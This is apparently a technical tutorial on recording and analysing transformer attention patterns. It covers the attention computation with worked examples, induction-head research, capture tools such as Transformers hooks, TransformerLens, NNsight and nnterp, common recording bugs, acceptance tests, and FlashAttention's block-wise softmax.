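# Recording and Analysing Attention Patterns in Transformer Models

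## What an attention pattern is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Most of this computation handles each position in the text separately. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions, and an attention pattern is the table of weights that sets how much information moves from one position to another. Many units called attention heads perform this operation in parallel, and each head produces a new table for every text. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, record these tables while a model runs and use them to find out what individual heads do.

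### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into n tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers, several hundred in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

A layer usually has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP, that transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part takes the current residual stream as input, normally after rescaling, and adds its result back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A forward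 pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation in a single notation, which shows that every part only adds to the residual stream. If we ignore the final normalisation, the logits are therefore a sum of separate contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding.

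### The computation in one head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined attention by this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each head has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at every position by each of them and so gets a query, a key and a value there, each a short vector of d numbers (often 64 or 128). Stacked as rows, these vectors form the matrices Q, K and V. The rest takes five steps:

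1. **Scores.** S = QKᵀ / √d. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by √d.
2. **Causal mask.** In a model that predicts the next token, a position may use only itself and earlier positions. The head therefore sets every score with j greater than i to minus infinity.
3. **Softmax.** The head exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row. The result is the attention pattern A. Masked entries become exactly zero and every row sums to one.
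4. **Mix.** AV gives each position a weighted average of the values at the positions it attends to.
5. **Output projection.** A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the mixed vector back to d_model numbers, and the model adds these to the residual stream.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical dot product has a magnitude of around 8. When scores are that far apart, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that its gradients then become too small for good training.

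They also described the last step a little differently, as joining the mixed vectors of all heads end to end and then multiplying by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that you get the same result if you cut this matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's vector by its block, and add the results. This is why one can speak of the output of a single head.

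Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking the dot product, and in those models the formula for S holds only for the rotated versions. Papers use the term "attention score" inconsistently. Strictly, it means the number before the softmax, but some papers use it for the weight after the softmax, and *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of small transformers on a copying task, uses it for a number that summarises a whole head.

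### A worked example

Take the three tokens "the cat sat" and a head with d = 2. Suppose its learned matrices have produced these vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| sat | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |

The query of "sat" has dot products 1, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by √2, about 1.414, gives scores of 0.71, 1.41 and 0. The same arithmetic for the other two queries fills in the score matrix:

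| Scores | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1.41 | 0 | 2.83 |
| sat | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |

The mask now removes the three entries above the diagonal. One of them is the largest score in the matrix, the 2.83 between "cat" and "sat", and it has no effect because "sat" comes later than "cat". In the last row the exponentials are 2.03, 4.11 and 1.00, with a total of 7.14, and dividing by that total gives the weights. The full pattern is:

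| Pattern | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0 |
| sat | 0.284 | 0.576 | 0.140 |

Each row corresponds to the token whose query is in use, and each column to a token it can attend to. In the bottom row, the head at "sat" puts 58% of its weight on "cat", 28% on "the" and 14% on "sat" itself. The first row carries no information because the first token can attend only to itself. Columns need not sum to one, and early columns tend to collect more weight because more tokens can attend to them. The weights in a row depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Adding 10 to every score in the row would leave the weights unchanged, so raw scores are not comparable between rows.

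At "sat", the weighted sum of the values is 0.284 × (4, 0) + 0.576 × (0, 1) + 0.140 × (1, 1) = (1.28, 0.72). If the residual stream has three dimensions and W_O has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), the head adds (1.28, 0.72, 0.56) to the vector at "sat".

"Cat" got the largest weight, twice that of "the", but contributed a shorter vector. The value vector for "cat" has length 1 and the one for "the" has length 4, so the weighted vectors have lengths 0.58 and 1.14. Elhage and colleagues often plot value-weighted patterns for this reason, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at the token read. Heads frequently put their weight on a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector there tends to be small.

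A matrix for hundreds of tokens has too many numbers to read one by one, so researchers draw it as an image and look for shapes. A bright diagonal means that tokens attend to themselves, and a bright first column means that many tokens attend to the start of the text. A line just below the diagonal marks a previous-token head, in which each token attends to the one before it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* gives a clear example in which the first layer's weight, averaged over nine heads and 32 short sequences, concentrates on that line.

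### What one can record

The pattern is one of several tensors (arrays of numbers) that a forward pass produces. For one prompt of n tokens and one layer with H heads, the main ones are:

| Tensor | Shape | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | n × H × d | Which keys would match this token when it is reading? |
| Keys | n × G × d | Which queries would match this token when others read it? |
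| Scores | H × n × n | How well does each query match each key, before the softmax makes the weights relative? |
| Pattern | H × n × n | How does each token divide its weight among the tokens it can read? |
| Values | n × G × d | What would a head move from this token if it put weight there? |
| Per-head output | n × H × d_model | What does each head add to the residual stream at this position? |
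| Residual stream | n × d_model | What has the model built up at this position so far? |

G equals H in the original design. In many current models, which use grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so G is smaller than H. Software usually adds a dimension in front for the batch, the set of prompts that run together, but the exact layout depends on the tool. TransformerLens is a Python library for recording and editing model internals. Its reference page, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, lists scores as batch × heads × tokens × tokens but patterns without the batch dimension, so it helps to print a tensor's shape before indexing into it.

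Some setups cannot record everything on the list. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports capturing queries, keys, values and the residual stream on vLLM, a serving engine that handles many requests at once. Scores and patterns could not be captured because the fused attention kernel never stores them.

### Why researchers record patterns

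Recording an attention pattern takes one forward pass and no additional training. Each entry has a definite meaning because it always refers to two known tokens. A single number from the residual stream does not, since one could rotate the whole vector space, together with the matrices that use it, and have the same model with different numbers in it. Attention is also the only way for one position to affect another, so the patterns of a forward pass show every route that information could have taken between tokens. Vaswani and colleagues printed some patterns in 2017, including those of two heads that seemed to connect the word "its" with what it referred to. Elhage and colleagues saved the patterns from one run and held them fixed in a second. In a model without MLPs, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens (again setting normalisation aside), so one can calculate what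 each token contributed. Researchers disagree about whether a large weight on its own shows that a token mattered to the output.

### The induction head

The best-known finding from this kind of work is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic were studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They displayed the value-weighted patterns of a two-layer model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and saw that some heads in the second layer often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. They acknowledged that one paragraph of a famous book is weak evidence, so they also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads behaved the same way.

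The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley". The induction head, one layer up, computes its keys from that stream, so its key at "Dursley" encodes that "Mrs" came before. The query at the second "Mrs" matches this key, so the head attends to "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token. If a block of N random tokens occurs twice in a row, the image of the pattern shows a stripe N − 1 places below the diagonal.

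Someone who looked only at the first head's pattern would see that it attends one token back, but not what purpose this serves. Two heads are also only the minimum for this mechanism. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed two of the induction heads also using the output of another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

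In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues extended the idea to bigger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A recorded attention pattern can establish prefix matching, but establishing copying requires the head's output. They then followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

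One-layer models showed neither change. This fits the formula, because with a single layer a score depends only on the reading token and the token it reads, not on what came before the token being read. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head blend every key with the key one position earlier, and in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too. Removing the induction heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rests mainly on correlation.

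Researchers still find these heads from recorded patterns. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied systems where a small trained network converts audio into vectors and passes them to a language model with frozen weights. They recorded patterns on blocks of 50 random tokens, each block repeated once, and picked the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in each language model. Then they set those heads' scores for the speech positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The share of words transcribed wrongly rose from about 3.5% to between 7.1 and 8.3% with Llama 3.2-3B, and from about 4% to between 23 and 54% with Gemma 2-2B, depending on the training run. The rise was smaller with Ministral 3-3B. Blocking ten random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

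Fedorchenko and Alumäe also found pairs of heads in one layer that both attend mostly to the speech but project what they take from it in nearly opposite directions, so that each cancels part of the other's output. With Llama, blocking one head of the pair raised the error rate to between 45 and 56%, while blocking both left it between 3.8 and 7.2%. They found the cancellation by comparing the per-head outputs; the two patterns alone would not have revealed it.

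## Capturing patterns in research code

A running model uses each attention pattern once, to mix the values, and then frees the memory. To record a pattern, you have to copy it before that happens. Nearly all research code does this in PyTorch, the framework most open models run in, and most of it starts from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of working versions of those models. The examples below use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its tokenizer splits "The cat sat on the mat" into six tokens, so a complete recording has 144 patterns of 6 × 6 numbers.

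### Asking the model for its patterns

The simplest method is an argument to the model:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
inputs = tok("The cat sat on the mat", return_tensors="pt")

with torch.no_grad():
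    out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

out.attentions[5].shape    # (1, 12, 6, 6)
```

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, `out.attentions` is a tuple of post-softmax attention weights, with one tensor per layer, each of shape batch × heads × tokens × tokens. The attribute is None unless `output_attentions=True` is set. Reading it by name is safer than indexing the output like a tuple, because indexing skips every attribute that is None, so the patterns may be in position 1 in one script and position 2 in another.

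The setting `attn_implementation="eager"` matters as much as the argument. The Transformers library can compute attention with several interchangeable functions, called backends. Eager attention, the plain one, computes and stores the whole pattern. The default is SDPA, a PyTorch function that picks a fast routine for the hardware. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes a backend as a function that returns the attention output and, optionally, the weights. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention compute the pattern block by block and never store it, so they have no weights to return.

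The library's response to a request for patterns under a fast backend has varied. In 2024 it printed a warning and fell back to eager attention, according to a note in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*. Some model classes refused the request instead. A user who wanted a faster backend for the speech recogniser Whisper described this problem in *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*. Word-level timestamps seemed to work only with eager attention, because the code that produces them turns on `output_attentions`. If you set the backend yourself, you don't depend on what a particular version does.

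You can also switch a loaded model with `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` and later switch it back. For a model that combines text and images, the loading argument can be a dictionary with one entry per part. Any part you leave out gets SDPA, so if you list only the text part, you will not get patterns from the vision part.

### Forward hooks

In PyTorch, the whole network is a module, and so is each layer, attention block and matrix inside it. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module finishes running. The hook receives the module's inputs and outputs and can copy or replace them.

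```python
saved = {}

def keep(layer):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        saved[layer] = output[1].detach().cpu()
    return hook

handles = [block.attn.register_forward_hook(keep(i))
           for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**inputs)
finally:
    for h in handles:
        h.remove()
```

The index in `output[1]` is needed because an attention module in Transformers 5 returns both its output and the weights. The layer around it keeps only the output. Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* shows the code for an Olmo 2 layer, where the relevant line is `hidden_states, _ = self.self_attn(...)`, and the underscore is Python's conventional name for an unused value. A hook on the whole layer would therefore miss the weights, so the hook has to go on the attention module.

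The function `keep` avoids a well-known bug in the shorter version, which uses a `lambda` inside the loop. Python looks up the loop variable when the hook runs, not when you define the hook. By then the loop has ended, so all twelve hooks write to `saved[11]` and the patterns from eleven layers are lost.

Forward hooks can access only what enters and leaves a module. They can't reach the scores before the softmax, or the rotated queries and keys in models that rotate them, because these are local variables inside the attention code, unless the next operation is its own module. A smaller problem is that module names vary between models. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script for one fails on the other. For an unfamiliar model, Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that logs a slice of every module's inputs and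 outputs to a nested file, which quickly shows where the attention weights appear.

Hooks are useful for reducing data as the model runs. If you only need each head's average weight on the previous token, the hook can compute that average and discard the attention pattern.

### How Transformers 5 collects its outputs

Asking the model for patterns used to be quite separate from hooking it. Each model's code gathered the weights layer by layer and packed them into a tuple. In version 5 the library does this with hooks of its own, which Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains. Each family of models has a table that links the name of an output to the class of module that produces it:

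```python
class ToyPreTrainedModel(PreTrainedModel):
    _can_record_outputs = {
        "hidden_states": ToyLayer,
        "attentions": ToyAttention,
        "cross_attentions": OutputRecorder(
            ToyAttention, index=1, layer_name="cross_attn"),
    }
```

A decorator called `capture_outputs` wraps the model's forward function. When you pass `output_attentions=True`, the decorator looks up "attentions" in the table and attaches forward hooks to the modules of the class listed there. Each hook saves the second item its module returns, and after the last layer the decorator adds the saved items to the result as a tuple. For "hidden_states", the hooks save the first item instead. If these defaults don't fit, you can use an `OutputRecorder`. Its `index` selects a different item, and its `layer_name` restricts the hooks to modules stored under a given name. You need `layer_name` when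 a model uses the same class for attention within a text and for cross-attention, where the tokens of one sequence attend to those of another.

You can also add entries at runtime. Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)* gives an example for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The example adds a recorder for the third item the router returns, and the model then accepts `output_selected_experts=True`. The same method works for anything a module returns, but like all forward hooks, it cannot reach local variables.

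The table must also name the exact class that the layers use, and a mismatch is hard to diagnose. If you write your own attention class, perhaps to save something extra, and build a model with it in place of the original, the table still names the original class. The model contains no module of that class, so the hook never fires. The library collects no patterns, even though the model runs and its predictions can still be correct.

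The remedy is to register the replacement instead of swapping it in by hand:

```python
from transformers.monkey_patching import register_patch_mapping

register_patch_mapping({"LlamaAttention": MyLlamaAttention})
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B")
type(model.model.layers[0].self_attn)    # should be MyLlamaAttention
```

`from_pretrained` then replaces the class and corrects the table. If you construct the model directly from a configuration, you have to do both yourself by constructing it inside `apply_patches` and then calling `patch_output_recorders(model)`. Hugging Face also warns against broad name patterns. In BERT, `BertAttention` contains the actual attention module, so a rule matching every class with "Attention" in its name would replace both and break the model.

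A less drastic way to run your own code inside attention is to register a new backend. The backend function receives the queries, keys, values and mask, so it can save any quantity it computes from them. It also needs a mask function registered under the same name. Hugging Face warns that the library otherwise skips the mask and passes None. Each token may then attend to later tokens.

### Hook points inside the computation

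TransformerLens works around the limits of forward hooks by adding modules for them to attach to. These modules, called hook points, return their input unchanged. One sits directly after the softmax and outputs the attention pattern, so a hook attached to it can read or edit the pattern before the model uses it to weight the values.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

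bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(inputs["input_ids"])

scores  = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores"]
pattern = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

Passing token IDs instead of a string ensures that this model receives the same six tokens as before. The cache contains the pattern and also the scores, which neither `output_attentions` nor an ordinary hook would give you.

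The developers originally rewrote every supported model inside the library so that they could put hook points wherever they liked. This gave the hook points the same names in every model, but each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a different design in April 2026. The new `TransformerBridge` loads Hugging Face's own model and wraps it. For each architecture, a short adapter records which modules are the embedding, the attention and so on, and attaches the standard hook points. Version 2.0 had supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 came with 48 architectures, though its support for models that replace some or all attention with other mechanisms was still preliminary.

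The bridge still runs some of its own attention code instead of Hugging Face's. According to the TransformerLens documentation, in models like GPT-2, where one matrix produces queries, keys and values together, the bridge itself turns the scores into a pattern and passes it through the hook point. The project compares each adapter's output with the original model's and publishes a list of the models it has checked end to end. It makes sense to check this list first and to repeat the comparison on your own prompts.

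Old scripts mostly still work. TransformerLens lists `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` among the functions that need no changes, and the old names of hook points remain as aliases. But the old loading function altered the weights by default and the bridge doesn't, so numbers computed from the residual stream can differ unless you call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. At release, the bridge also lacked the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs or loading only its first layers. Larson hoped to add multi-GPU loading within three months of the release.

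### Reading variables from the running code

NNsight gives you access to a model while it runs, without changing the model's code. You write your experiment inside a `with` block. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) explains that NNsight turns the operations in the block into a graph, inserts this graph into the model's own computation, and runs the two together. You get back only the values you marked with `.save()`. Because the graph is a self-contained object, you can also send it to a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps models as large as Llama 3.1 405B loaded for researchers to share.

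For the most part NNsight works with module inputs and outputs, as hooks do. For attention patterns the important addition is a feature called `source`, which gives access to the intermediate variables of a forward function. The names of these variables depend on how somebody wrote that particular model, so you have to look at the code before you can ask for one. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presented a thin layer over NNsight that does this looking up for you:

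```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

std = StandardizedTransformer(name, enable_attention_probs=True)
with std.trace("The cat sat on the mat"):
    pattern = std.attention_probabilities[5].save()   # (1, 12, 6, 6)
```

The layers have the same names in every supported model, and `attention_probabilities` can be read or edited. The flag is necessary because the library has to load the model with eager attention. When it loads a model, nnterp tests that module outputs have the right shapes, that attention weights sum to one, that edits change the model's output, and that skipping layers does not break causality. Dumas reports that these tests caught a change in Transformers 4.54 on the day it came out, when layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a plain tensor instead of a tuple. He calls them sanity checks, which can miss subtle errors.

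The weak point is that nnterp depends on variable names. If Hugging Face renames the variable that holds the attention weights, nnterp can't access patterns until someone updates it. Dumas listed this access as unfinished for four model classes, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. His paper also leaves access to queries, keys and values to future work, so you still need plain NNsight for those.

One of the project's own examples needs a correction before you use it. nnterp's *Advanced Features* shows how to remove all attention to the first token, by setting the first column of the pattern to zero and dividing each row by its new sum. In a causal model the first token can attend only to itself. Its row is now all zeros, and dividing it by zero gives "not a number". In the next layer every later token computes a score with the first token's key, so the fault spreads to all positions and the logits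 are useless. Leaving the first row alone solves the problem:

```python
with std.trace("The cat sat on the mat"):
    p = std.attention_probabilities[5]
    original = p.clone().save()
    p[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0
    p /= p.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = std.logits.save()
```

The code calls `clone()` before saving the pattern because the edits change the tensor in place. Without the clone, the saved tensor would contain the edited pattern instead of the original.

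### Choosing a tool

When Dumas compared the libraries in 2025, users had to choose between consistent names in TransformerLens and exact behaviour in NNsight. TransformerLens 3.0 has removed most of that contrast, since both libraries now run Hugging Face's code. The remaining difference is that TransformerLens reaches the attention pattern through an adapter that someone has written and checked, while NNsight and nnterp depend on the wording of the model's source code.

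Pyvene, a 2024 library by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is designed for changing activations. You specify which activations to change and how, and the library carries this out, for example by running a model on one prompt with some activations taken from another. It suits experiments that you want to describe in a file and repeat exactly. For plain recording, it takes more setup than the alternatives.

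| Tool | Good for | Breaks or falls short when |
|---|---|---|
| `output_attentions` | Whole patterns from a model in Transformers, without another library | You need scores, or want to edit the pattern; the backend is not eager; someone replaced the attention class |
| Forward hooks | Models outside Transformers; reducing patterns to a few numbers during the run | The quantity is a local variable; module names or return values change |
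| TransformerLens 3 | Reading and editing scores and patterns with one set of names | Nobody has written or checked an adapter for the architecture |
| NNsight | Unusual models, intermediate variables, models too large for your own machine | The model's code changes; the script moves to another model family |
| nnterp | The same experiment on many model families | The variable that holds the weights gets a new name; the class is not yet supported |
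| pyvene | Repeatable swaps of activations between runs | You only want to record |

To look at patterns, you can pass them to BertViz or CircuitsVis, which draw them in a notebook and do no recording of their own:

```python
from bertviz import head_view
import circuitsvis as cv

labels = tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(inputs["input_ids"][0])
head_view(out.attentions, labels)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=labels, attention=out.attentions[5][0])
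```

BertViz writes the text in two columns and draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. This works well for a sentence, but on a page of text the lines cover each other and the display becomes slow. CircuitsVis draws each head as a grid, in which the stripes of previous-token and induction heads are easy to recognise. It takes the heads of one layer without a batch dimension, which is why the extra `[0]` is needed. Both tools show whatever labels you provide, so if you tokenize the text a second time with different settings, the picture can look convincing even though every label is one place off.

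### Common slips

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of numbers to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Many models apply it to the attention weights, GPT-2 at a rate of 10%, and the Transformers library normally returns the weights after dropout. In section 1's example, the row for "sat" was (0.284, 0.576, 0.140). If dropout removes the last entry and divides the others by 0.9, you record (0.316, 0.640, 0), which sums to 0.956, and the result changes between runs. `from_pretrained` switches dropout off. A model you built from a configuration or took out of a training loop may still have dropout on, and `model.eval()` turns it off. `torch.no_grad()` leaves dropout on, although people often assume otherwise, because it only stops PyTorch from storing what it needs to compute gradients.

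If you leave out `torch.no_grad()`, every tensor you store stays linked to the computation that produced it. PyTorch can't free the memory used by that computation while your list of patterns exists, so memory use grows with each prompt until the program crashes. `detach()` cuts the link, and `cpu()` copies the tensor from the GPU to main memory. On a machine without a GPU, neither call copies the numbers, so you need `clone()` if later code edits the tensor in place. Otherwise your record changes too. Even without gradients, the patterns soon take up a lot of memory, because their size grows with the square of the prompt length. At GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the 144 patterns from a single prompt take about 600 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

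Hooks stay attached until you remove them. It's easy to run a notebook cell twice, and then two sets of hooks fire on each pass. This makes no difference if the hook stores patterns in a dictionary, but a hook that appends to a list records everything twice. A forgotten hook that edits the pattern is worse, since it affects every later experiment in the session. Putting `remove()` in a `finally` clause, as above, removes the hook even if the model stops with an error halfway. Edits in an NNsight `with` block apply to that run only. Class replacements in Transformers last longest. Once you register one, it applies to every model you load until you call `clear_patch_mapping()`.

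A hook can also change the model by accident. If it returns anything other than `None`, PyTorch uses the returned value as the module's output. A one-line hook that stores a tensor with `saved.setdefault(i, output[1])` does this because `setdefault` returns the stored value. The layer then receives the attention pattern where it expects the attention output. The program usually stops because the shapes don't match, but this isn't guaranteed.

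Generation changes the shapes. When a model writes text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that each new step processes only the newest token:

```python
gen = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=3, do_sample=False,
                     output_attentions=True, return_dict_in_generate=True)
[tuple(step[5].shape) for step in gen.attentions]
# [(1, 12, 6, 6), (1, 12, 1, 7), (1, 12, 1, 8)]
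```

`gen.attentions` has one entry per step, and each entry has one tensor per layer. The first step processes the whole prompt and gives a square pattern. Each later step gives a single row, one column longer than the one before. To build one matrix, you add zeros to the right of the shorter rows and stack them. For this nine-token text, the matrix is 8 × 8 because the model never processes the last token it generates. Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and their rows stop growing once the window is full. The hook in the earlier example would overwrite its entry at each step and keep only the final row.

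If you don't need the patterns while the model is generating text, it is easier to finish generating first and then run the complete text through the model once without a cache. The causal mask ensures that each token attends to the same tokens as during generation, so you get the same weights, apart from rounding, in one square matrix.

### Acceptance tests

Four tests catch most of these errors in a few seconds. It is best to run them on one short, unpadded prompt whenever you change the model, library version or recording code.

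```python
def check_pattern(p, heads, n):
    assert p.shape[-3:] == (heads, n, n)
    sums = p.float().sum(dim=-1)
    assert (sums - 1).abs().max() < 0.005
    assert p.triu(diagonal=1).abs().max() == 0

n = inputs["input_ids"].shape[1]
for p in out.attentions:
    check_pattern(p, heads=12, n=n)
```

If you get None instead of a tensor, the backend is probably not eager, or the library's hooks target a class that you replaced. Occasionally the library has a bug. An early release of version 5 returned None for the image-and-text model CLIP until Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected it. An extra row and column usually mean that a tool has added a BOS token, a special token that many models expect at the start. A single row means that you recorded a generation step. For GPT-2, a last dimension of 64 or 768 means that the hook took the wrong item and recorded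 the output of one head (64) or of the whole attention module (768).

The tolerance of 0.005 for the row sums allows for rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores each number to within about 0.4%, so a row's sum can be off by about 0.004. Larger deviations that change from run to run are a sign of dropout. If some entries are negative or well above one, they are probably scores from before the softmax. If the columns sum to one and the rows don't, some step has swapped the last two dimensions. In some models, even a correct recording fails the check. In gpt-oss, for example, each head has an extra learned score that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one.

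Any weight above the diagonal means that a token attended to a later one. This is normal in an encoder such as BERT, and the Transformers library can also run many causal models without their mask if you set `is_causal=False`. Otherwise the mask is wrong, possibly because a custom backend has no registered mask function or because a handmade mask is in the wrong format. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so a permitted position needs a 0 and a forbidden one needs minus infinity. According to Hugging Face, a common mistake is to supply 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. Adding 1 to a score only multiplies its exponential by 2.72. With five tokens and equal scores, the first token would put 40% of its weight on itself and 15% on each of the four later tokens. The rows still sum to one, so only the test above the diagonal detects this error.

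Switching backends to record attention can cause the same mistake. SDPA accepts a boolean mask, but eager attention adds the mask to the attention scores. PyTorch treats true as 1 and false as 0 in an addition, so a mask that worked with SDPA no longer masks correctly.

The last test compares the logits with and without recording:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    plain = model(**inputs).logits
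    # attach the recording hooks here
    recorded = model(**inputs).logits
    # remove them again
assert torch.equal(plain, recorded)
```

Copying a tensor doesn't change the computation, so on the same machine and backend, the logits with and without the recording hooks should normally agree to the last digit. If they don't, a hook may be returning a value, an earlier hook may still be attached, or dropout may be on. Comparing eager attention with the backend you normally use requires a tolerance, because the two add up the same numbers in a different order. Small differences scattered over all logits are harmless, but a different top prediction on an easy prompt is worth investigating, starting with the mask. With TransformerLens in compatibility mode, log-probabilities are a better comparison than logits, because one of its changes to the weights shifts all logits at a position by the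 same amount.

Patterns stored under the wrong layer pass all four tests. You can find this error by recording patterns for the same tokens with two methods, such as `output_attentions` and your own hooks, and comparing the results layer by layer.

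## Recovering patterns that fused kernels never store

Every method in the last section copies the attention pattern from memory while the model runs. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention never store the full pattern, so these methods don't work with them, but you can recompute the exact weights from the queries and keys.

Fused kernels reduce memory traffic by not storing the pattern. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) exploits the speed difference between two kinds of GPU memory. An A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. Eager attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the pattern and reads that back to multiply it by the values. FlashAttention loads blocks of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory,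 does all the steps there and writes the result to main memory. For one training step of attention in GPT-2 medium, this cut the traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it took more arithmetic operations.

### The block-by-block softmax

A softmax weight depends on the whole row, because the total in the denominator includes every key. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ), and the sum of the value vectors weighted by those exponentials (O). They start at m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and O = 0. For each new block of keys, with scores s_j and values v_j, the kernel computes:

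- m′ = max(m, largest s_j in the block)
- a = exp(m − m′)
- ℓ ← aℓ + Σ exp(s_j − m′)
- O ← aO + Σ exp(s_j − m′) v_j
- m ← m′

After the last block, the output is O / ℓ. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials at or below one, so they can't overflow. The factor a corrects the contributions of earlier blocks, which were computed with the old maximum.

Take one query and four keys in two blocks of two, with scores that make the arithmetic easy:

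| Key | Block | Score | exp(score) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | 2 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 | (2, 2) |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 8) |

In the first block the maximum is ln 2, so the exponentials are 0.5 and 1. This gives ℓ = 1.5 and O = 0.5 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 4) = (2, 4). In the second block the maximum rises to ln 4, so a = 0.5, and the new exponentials are 1 and 0.25. ℓ becomes 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.25 = 2, and O becomes 0.5 × (2, 4) + (2, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 8) = (3, 6). The output is (3, 6) / 2 = (1.5, 3).

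The ordinary softmax gives the same result. The exponentials 1, 2, 4 and 1 add up to 8, the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, and the weighted values add up to (1.5, 3). But the kernel never held all four weights at once. After the first block, key 2 had two thirds of the weight, and its final weight of 0.25 depended on scores that the kernel had not yet computed. By the time the kernel computed those scores, it had discarded the scores from the first block.

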